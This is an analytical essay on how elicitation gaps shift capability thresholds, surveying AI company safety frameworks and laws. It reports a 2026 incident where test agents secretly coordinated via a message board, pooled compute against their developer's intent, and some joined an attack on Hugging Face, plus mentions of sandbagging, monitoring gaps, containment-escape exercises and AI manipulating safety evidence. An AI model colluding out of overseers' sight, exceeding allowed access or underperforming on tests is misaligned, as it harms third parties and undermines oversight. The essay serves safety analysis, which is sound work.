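In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI intended them to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

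Each agent had its own task and compute, but by sharing results the agents could use the compute from many runs on a common project. METR found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that helped the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. One agent did much of the coordinating. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise concludes that pooling work and compute took the agents' abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

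A test of what one agent can do with one budget may not put an upper limit on what a thousand agents can do with a thousand budgets. The difference is hard to quantify because the group of agents reached a milestone rather than earning a score, and it wasted much of its effort. Agents interfered with each other's work, and some kept going for days because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve the test results.

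The incident is weaker evidence about how a deployed research agent would behave. These agents were under test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses for its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, running with a very large amount of reasoning. The tasks also encouraged desperate measures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An agent doing ordinary research can usually report that it is stuck and get a new assignment.

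A research deployment, however, may allow much of what the test forbade. Research agents need to share code, data and results, so they could pool their effort without breaking any rule. OpenAI already trains and deploys systems in which agents delegate work to each other. Many research problems may also turn out to be impossible, and an agent can't always tell which. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a large group of agents can do than of how often such a group would form against its developer's wishes.

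METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

### Diminishing returns

In UK AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was a twentyfold increase. Repeating that gain would take a billion tokens per attempt, and repeating it again would take 20 billion. If costs rose in proportion from the $10 average at 50 million tokens, those attempts would cost about $200 and $4,000. A leading AI company could pay that for a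 task it cared about, but most criminals could not pay it for hundreds of tasks.

Irregular has proposed finding a sensible stopping point by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts have time to finish, then rises once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The method suits an ordinary business, which wants many successes at a low price. It is less useful for setting a danger threshold if a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

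Some scores eventually stop rising as an agent uses more tokens. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on the institute's simulated networks. When McFadyen and colleagues later used a newer version of the model, its progress on The Last Ones levelled off at a high but incomplete score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. A developer whose curve flattens has some reason to think that more tokens alone won't help. But McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and they caution that the setup may be what flattens a curve. If the agent builds a better tool, the curve may rise again.

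### When nobody can check the answer

Extra compute helps most when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each question on Humanity's Last Exam. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

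A partly reliable check helps less than one might expect. Suppose the model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts uses a check that accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong ones. Fifty attempts would produce, on average, 2.5 correct answers and nearly 5 wrong ones that passed. An agent that picked one of these at random would be right about a third of the time, far below the 92% that the formula gives.

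Conceptual alignment research has few reliable checks, so repeated attempts may add little to it. Experiments are easier to judge, but running fifty of them may take many more chips than the agent's own reasoning. By contrast, an agent trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether it has succeeded. UK AISI has found the strongest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, and thinks they may be weaker where feedback is absent or slow. Like self-made tools, spare compute may therefore add more to some of an agent's dangerous abilities than to conceptual work.

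### Metering the agent's compute

A developer can measure and limit the compute its own agents use, which it can't do for someone who steals the model. If it has tested a model with 50 million tokens per task, it can limit the deployed agent to the same amount. As long as that limit works, the developer doesn't need to know what the model could do with all of the company's chips.

The limit must apply to the combined effort of everyone who contributes to a task. A limit on each agent would not have stopped the agents in the July incident from pooling their effort, because hundreds of them could each have stayed within it. OpenAI had some warning. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders responding to the outage didn't know about the message board. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring,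 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

Epoch's pricing mistake shows that even a simple measure of cost can be wrong by a factor of nearly two. Setting the limit in tokens would avoid that error, but a developer would still have to decide which tokens belong to which task. This gets harder when an agent saves its results and others build on them weeks later.

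## How each choice moves the threshold and narrows the usable band

The experiments on attackers and deployed agents measure gains in percentage points, ratios of test scores and lengths of task, so a developer has to put the results on one scale to compare the three reference actors. The time horizon is convenient because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that is meaningful outside the test, and because horizons have tended to double at a fairly regular pace.

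### The formula

Three quantities determine the threshold and the band: the danger level D, the lower edge L, and the reference actor's elicitation gap g. D and L are measured here as time horizons.

A model that scores T on the tests has a horizon of g × T in the actor's hands. It reaches the danger level when g × T equals D, so the danger threshold is

T = D / g

The usable band runs from L to T. Since horizons grow by doubling, it makes sense to express the width of the band in doublings:

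log2(T / L) = log2(D / (gL))

The logarithm is the number of times L has to double to reach T. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the band's duration, from the first useful model to the first that crosses the threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that models become useful at a horizon of 20 hours and dangerous at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Suppose also that horizons double every four months.

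| Elicitation gap (g) | Danger threshold (T) | Width of the band | Duration of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 hours | 3 doublings | 12 months |
| 2 | 80 hours | 2 doublings | 8 months |
| 4 | 40 hours | 1 doubling | 4 months |
| 8 | 20 hours | None | 0 months |

Each time the gap doubles, the band narrows by one doubling, whatever the values of D and L. With a gap of eight, models become too dangerous as soon as they become useful.

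A developer won't know the gap exactly. If the gap could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the threshold could be anywhere from about 107 hours down to 27, and the band could last anywhere from about 9.7 months down to 1.7. A developer that chooses 27 hours to be safe gives up eight months of useful work if the gap turns out to be 1.5. If it chooses 107 hours and the gap is 6, then by the time it acts, the model will have a horizon of 640 hours, four times the danger level, when the other actor uses it.

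The danger level also depends on the actor's chips and on how closely the developer can monitor the actor. The threshold would therefore be 80 hours both for a thief with a gap of 4 and a danger level of 320 hours and for an agent with a gap of 2 and a danger level of 160 hours.

### How long a doubling takes

The example's four-month doubling time matches METR's original time-horizon plot, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it. In January, METR found a slower average doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, which begins with GPT-2. At that pace, with no gap, the band would last about 19 months instead of 12, and each doubling of the gap would shorten it by more than six months.

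OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check against real work. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the rate was about ten points lower on the longer tasks, and both rates rose by a little over twenty points. That suggests the length of task the agents could complete at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months, though four numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

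In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the same company's data very differently. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Both readings could be right, because they use different success rates and periods. If so, the length of task agents can sometimes complete may be growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

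Progress inside a company may also be faster or slower than the public trend. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which doesn't translate directly into doublings of the time horizon. But if a company's progress were 1.9 times as fast as the trend in the example, its twelve-month band would last a little over six months.

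A short band may contain very few models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. On that schedule, a developer might finish training three models within a four-month band, but only one or two within a band of 1.7 months. METR says measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, which would take up a noticeable part of the shorter band.

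### How well a test can place a model in the band

Every threshold in the example is above 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This works well only if the tests include enough tasks that the model usually fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, a few results can move the crossing point a long way.

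Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the band in the example. A developer with a similar result could not tell whether its model was well below the band's lower edge or already past a threshold of 40 hours.

How evaluators analyse the results also matters more at this end of the scale. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. An error of that size corresponds to about 1.3 months in the example.

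METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published results from them in November. These should help with the shortage of hard tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. METR estimates how long each task takes people by averaging successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ from one another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether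 METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does no harm if the developer also sets D and L from the same tests, because the band depends only on the ratio between D and L. But if the developer sets D from an argument about the real world, such as how many weeks of expert work an attack would need, a factor of 2.3 moves the upper edge by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months.

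Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily elsewhere. This flat stretch is far below the range in the example, but there could be another among longer tasks. A model that reached such a stretch would pass through several doublings quickly, so the band would be shorter than the average pace suggests.

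### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can also express an elicitation gap as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a researcher tests a model trained with compute C, adds an improvement such as a web browser, and tests the model again. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the new score.

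Toolformer was a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, although OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved the model more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it took only about 0.1% of the original training compute.

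Most of the improvements in the 2023 survey had gains above 5, and some above 20. Many of these figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and often knew only that an improved model had beaten a larger one. They had little confidence in any single estimate. They also proposed a "safety buffer", which means applying protections at a lower level of ability than the one thought to be dangerous. Dividing D by g creates such a buffer and makes its size explicit.

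Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain from the early ones at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude models, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. The gain also varied by subject. One version of Claude gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on a science test. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

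A developer can't use these figures as g without knowing how the time horizon grows with training compute. If the horizon grew with the square root of compute (an assumption for illustration), a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would produce an elicitation gap of about 3.2, and the band in the example would last a little over five months. If the horizon grew in direct proportion to compute, the gap would be 10 and there would be no band.

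The figures also describe improvements that developers now use routinely. They show how far a model's ability can rise after its first training, but an attacker gains an advantage only from methods missing from the developer's tests. Estimating the combined effect of several future improvements is harder still. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, attempted such a forecast and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. If two methods fix the same weakness, adding or multiplying their separate gains could overstate the total.

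Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a possible check on the developer's own effort. They used thousands of published and new test results to estimate the high end of the scores that models reach with a given amount of initial training compute and current methods of further training. If a developer's model scores far below that level, there is a good chance somebody else could get more out of it. A score at that level is less informative, because a thief might use methods that nobody has published.

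### Which gaps anyone has measured

The evidence on the reference actors is uneven, and most of it comes from fields other than AI research.

| Reference actor | Elicitation gap | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluators | 1 | True by definition, because their tests set the scale |
| Outside attackers: biology and cybersecurity | Probably close to 1 for gpt-oss, compared with thorough tests | A bound from one worst-case study |
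| Outside attackers: AI research | Probably below 1 for most thieves, and perhaps above 1 for a state | A guess |
| Deployed agent with self-made tools | 1.00 to 1.07 on familiar work, 1.13 to 1.81 on games | Measurements, as ratios of test scores |
| Deployed agent with more compute | About 7 in cybersecurity | A measurement, as a ratio of time horizons |
| Deployed agent with both, doing AI research | Unknown | A guess |

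The gap of 1 for the developer's evaluators means that a developer using them as the reference actor makes no allowance for anyone who does better. It doesn't measure how good their tests are.

Self-made tools raised the test score on one set of games from 43 to 77, but that could correspond to a large or a small increase in the length of task a model can complete, so only the cybersecurity figure fits the formula directly. With a gap of 7, the threshold in the example falls to about 23 hours, and the band lasts just over three weeks.

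That result assumes that a developer tests with 2.5 million tokens and deploys with 50 million. It also assumes that AI research responds to extra compute as strongly as hacking does, although some other fields responded less strongly. No one has measured how much an agent gains from better tools and more compute together. The gaps would multiply if the two kinds of help were independent, but repeated attempts can partly make up for a poor tool, so the combined gap is probably smaller than the product. METR has outlined research that could help set a safety margin for later improvements, but a developer choosing a number today would still have to rely heavily on judgement.

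### One number for many abilities

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, although a model can be far better at one kind of work than another. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

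The abilities that alignment research needs may be among the slower ones to develop. In METR's November tests, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research. If a model needs a longer software horizon before it can do such work, L rises while D stays the same.

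Estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete differ greatly between real work and benchmarks. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and that the figure at Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may exist because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's staff already know their own code and do the same work faster.

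Taken at face value, the OpenAI ratio would mean that a model needs a test horizon of 660 hours to do 20 hours of real research. If D stayed where it is in the example, the model would pass the danger level long before it became useful. But speeding up a rival's AI research is also messy real work, so D for that danger should rise by about the same factor as L, and the band would stay three doublings wide. The band disappears only if the danger comes from something closer to a clean test, such as breaking into a computer system.

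Usefulness and danger may also require different success rates. A researcher who can't easily check an agent's work may need it to succeed 80% of the time, while an attacker may need only one success. For Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon was about 4 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%, a difference of at least two doublings. If the 20 hours in the example were a horizon at 80% success, L would be about 80 hours on the 50% scale, and the twelve-month band would shrink to four months. Where people can easily check the work, they can tolerate more failures, and the band would shrink less.

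The gap g varies by task and by model, so a developer worried about both hacking and AI research needs a separate g for each. If g also grows as models become more capable, as the experiments with token budgets and scaffolds suggest, a threshold based on last year's gap will be too high.

### When the extra effort also helps alignment research

So far L has stayed fixed while g changed. But better tools and more compute can make a model useful earlier as well as dangerous earlier. If the effort behind a gap of 4 also halves L, from 20 hours to 10, the band becomes

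log2(160 / (4 × 10)) = 2 doublings, or 8 months instead of 4

If the effort helped alignment research as much as it raised the danger, the full twelve months would return.

How much the band narrows depends heavily on the reference actor. A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights does nothing for the developer's alignment research, so L doesn't change and the band narrows by the whole gap. An agent that builds better tools while doing alignment research improves the work the developer wants from it, so for the same gap and danger level, it narrows the band less than the thief does.

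Better testing alone makes the developer's measurements more accurate but doesn't give it more time. Suppose the developer raises the token limit in its tests from 2.5 million to 50 million, and all its models' horizons rise sevenfold. The gap falls from 7 to 1 and the threshold rises from 23 hours to 160, but the model's score rises by the same factor, so it crosses the threshold on the same day. If alignment work still runs on the smaller budget, the score at which the model becomes useful for that work also rises sevenfold, from 20 hours to 140, and the band still lasts about three weeks. To gain time, the developer has to use the larger budget for alignment research too.

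The time gained depends on whether extra compute helps with the work. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the larger budget multiplies the agent's horizon by 7 for hacking but by only 1.5 for conceptual alignment research. On the original tests, the threshold is then about 23 hours and the lower edge about 13, so the band lasts about three months.

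## Which actor company policies and laws name

Policies and laws partly restrict whose elicitation gap a developer can allow for, and how much of the usable band is left depends on that choice. Most of them describe an attacker who wants to misuse the model, but few specify how much money, compute or time the attacker has. For AI research, companies mostly set their thresholds by how much the model speeds up their own staff.

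### OpenAI's adversary

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. A threat model describes how a particular catastrophe could happen, so the adversary changes with the danger. For known biological weapons, the adversary is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field. For new ones, it can be an expert. For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes what the model could do to well-defended targets but doesn't specify an attacker.

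To approximate the adversary, testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They should also allow for the adversary's likely access. OpenAI's example is fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released", as it did with gpt-oss. The example doesn't cover weights that might be stolen. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, so its tests may provide little evidence of what a thief could do by retraining the model.

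OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promises to account for this uncertainty and to reassess its tests as techniques improve. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI mentioned no safety buffer to turn this lower bound into the upper bound that a danger test needs. In effect, OpenAI accepted that the elicitation gap may exceed one but did not say what value to use.

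In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws, while keeping its older document as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework repeats the lower-bound wording but adds "appropriate safety margins". For example, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This precaution is useful, but it leaves open how large the margin should be, and evaluators might still wrongly rule out a dangerous ability because their elicitation was weak.

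In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, but according to AI Lab Watch, it ignored that promise. The 2025 wording is easier to satisfy because it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what a tester might do when outsiders will have the model's weights.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced a further revision. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, which Axios described as a rewrite. No new version seems to have appeared by late November, and OpenAI was still using the existing levels that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that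 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to argue that a model is safe because the people with access won't misuse it. If OpenAI vets its customers successfully, the remaining attackers are mainly those who deceive the company, take over a customer's account or steal the model. There should be fewer of them, but they may well be more skilled than the average customer.

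### Anthropic's attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a more explicit standard for elicitation than OpenAI's. It required evaluators to have enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do. They also had to assume that someone might steal the weights, and to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed the same policy's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Before that, it explicitly excluded only insiders who were both. If a developer's security isn't meant to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights, its tests should cover what that employee, or whoever receives the weights, could do with the model.

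Anthropic's first policy also put a number on one kind of margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", but in October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it used observation and rough forecasts. A number in a policy therefore only partly answers AI Lab Watch's objection, because the developer also needs a way to measure the margin.

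Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, describes different actors for different dangers.

| Danger | Who could cause it with the model | Whom developers should guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Individual users and fairly small teams, including thieves |
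| New chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Well-resourced groups, including any with stolen or modified weights |
| Sabotage | A misaligned AI system that a company relies on heavily | The AI system |
| Automated AI research | Anyone able to use the model for research | Groups with the backing of leading states, insiders with the most access, and the AI system |

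The description of the weapons team is unusually useful to an evaluator because a developer could hire people with similar training, give them a similar budget and see how far they get. There is no equally specific description of the state-backed group in the last row, although its compute and research skill matter more to the result.

The most demanding attacker in the policy appears in the right-hand column, which contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that stopped alone might leave AI development to less careful rivals. Its own plans for automated research include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, and tests of its models' alignment.

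Anthropic thinks protecting a model from state-backed thieves would probably require security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). But RAND designed SL5 to protect against the operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and stealing a model that automates AI research could well be one of them. A developer at SL4 would therefore still need to consider how much capability some of those states could elicit from a stolen model.

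Under the policy, which attacker counts as the strongest also depends on agreements between developers. Actors under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the states and companies best at elicitation joined such a regime, the strongest remaining thief might have a much smaller elicitation gap, and the danger threshold could rise. The threshold would have to fall again if the regime broke down.

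### Why research thresholds point to the developer's own staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways, neither of which is defined by a test score or a level of help to an attacker. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

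The doubling in the rate of progress must hold against both of Anthropic's baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

The company gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two normal years are worth

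9 × 9 = 81

so doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase in one year. This is much harder than doubling the amount of work researchers do. In the earlier formula for research output, with the supply of compute fixed, doubling the output takes about 2.7 times as much labour if a is 0.3, and about ten times as much if a is 0.7. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken the previous wording to mean doubled productivity.

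To measure acceleration, Anthropic has to look at what its whole research staff achieves with its models, which makes that staff the reference actor. This avoids some problems with short tests. If agents build better tools or use spare chips well, the benefit should show up in the pace of progress without anyone having to predict it.

The pace also depends on things other than the model, such as how many chips a company has. A company with few chips might speed up only a little using a model that would double the rate of progress at a rival with more chips. If the rival stole the model, the company would have had no warning from the threshold.

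A developer can also slow its own progress without making its models less capable. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days. The delay may be a sensible protection. But if it slows research, it also moves Anthropic away from its threshold, even though someone who stole the model would have no reason to wait.

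OpenAI uses its own researchers as the reference actor too. A model reaches High for self-improvement when it has the same effect as giving each of them a very capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, the model lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

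OpenAI's lagging indicator therefore requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because the companies use different baselines and measure progress differently, but a model could plausibly count as dangerous under one policy and fall well within the limits of the other.

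The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach. One of its levels for AI research covers models that have substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another covers models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. In its tests more generally, the company adds scaffolding to approximate the systems people are likely to build with the model.

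### Anthropic's finding of November 2026

Anthropic now says it has met its AI research threshold. Less than a year ago, in February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but reported that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective.

By August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. The uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

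The next changes appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced it had determined that the threshold was met. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

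A day before the last filing, Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said the company did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A company has good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and waiting for them would mean acting late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not pass on because of Anthropic's redactions.

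Anthropic also can't use the finding to determine which of its models are too capable to use for alignment research. A threshold at the upper edge of the usable band has to distinguish between individual models, but this one describes a company's pace over several generations of models. Anthropic could meet it while every model it currently runs is safe to use, or fail to meet it while one of them is already dangerous when used by someone else.

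Meeting the threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to the security, logging and alignment work described above, and the company says it is still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of development. Anthropic did not expect that it could safely use Claude to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

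### How the policies treat a misaligned agent

OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate "threat actors attempting to misuse the model". That doesn't include a misaligned agent, which OpenAI deals with mainly through safeguards. The company may argue that the model can't cause the harm alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that monitoring and restricted access would stop it.

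The 2025 framework requires only security controls for a model that reaches the High level for self-improvement. For a model with High cyber ability, it also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. AI Lab Watch criticised this difference, which does seem poorly suited to a developer that wants AI to do alignment research, because an untrustworthy research agent could do harm without being especially good at hacking.

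If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, known as sandbagging, OpenAI may either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored. AI Lab Watch wanted a similar buffer for every test, but OpenAI proposes it only for sandbagging.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models that are at least as capable with tools as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

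OpenAI has also begun to use its models as stand-ins for a misaligned agent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. The stand-ins can have the same abilities as the agents they represent, and they work in groups, as the agents did in July. But the exercise tests whether containment holds, so it can raise the danger level without showing how much research ability an agent could elicit from itself.

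Anthropic sets a separate threshold for misaligned AI, which a system reaches when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it is skilled enough at autonomous work and subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible. Early on, Anthropic would accept a fairly simple safety case based mostly on what the model can't do. Such a case depends directly on good elicitation. Later, when AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety, Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the systems have manipulated that evidence.

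### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the official text that deals most directly with elicitation. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation and to reducing the risk that a model deceives its testers. It suggests fine-tuning, prompting, and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools.

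At a minimum, the appendix also requires elicitation to match both what the relevant misuse actors could do and how the developer expects people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools. The Code thus covers outside attackers and at least part of what a deployed agent could do. A developer that tests with 2.5 million tokens but plans to deploy the agent with 50 million would struggle to argue that its test matches the expected use.

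The standard is weaker for tools that an agent invents after deployment, and the Code doesn't specify whether evaluators should let the agent improve its scaffold before the test. It also doesn't set a budget for a misuse actor, so a company could comply by assuming a fairly weak actor.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and set their own thresholds. It doesn't specify whose elicitation effort those thresholds should reflect. But it covers the risk of models evading human control, including some risks from use inside the company, so OpenAI has added levels for loss of control to its compliance framework. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

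The law may still affect the danger level. To comply, OpenAI considers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Its own Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The same attacker could probably cause the smaller harm with a less capable model, so the threshold would have to be lower to protect against it.

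New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that came closer to addressing elicitation. It would have required developers to examine whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying a model, running it with more compute or combining it with other software. Later amendments made the act much more like California's law.

In draft guidance on misuse issued in January 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, asks developers to identify likely threat actors and consider their capabilities. The guidance lets developers choose the actor. It deals with deliberate misuse, so it doesn't address an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes.

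| Text | Actor named | Resources specified | Misaligned agent covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The adversary in each threat model; OpenAI's researchers for self-improvement | Best available scaffolds and settings; fine-tuning if OpenAI releases the weights | Yes, mainly through safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Novices, experts and small organisations, depending on the danger | A safety margin of unstated size | Yes, with mostly exploratory levels |
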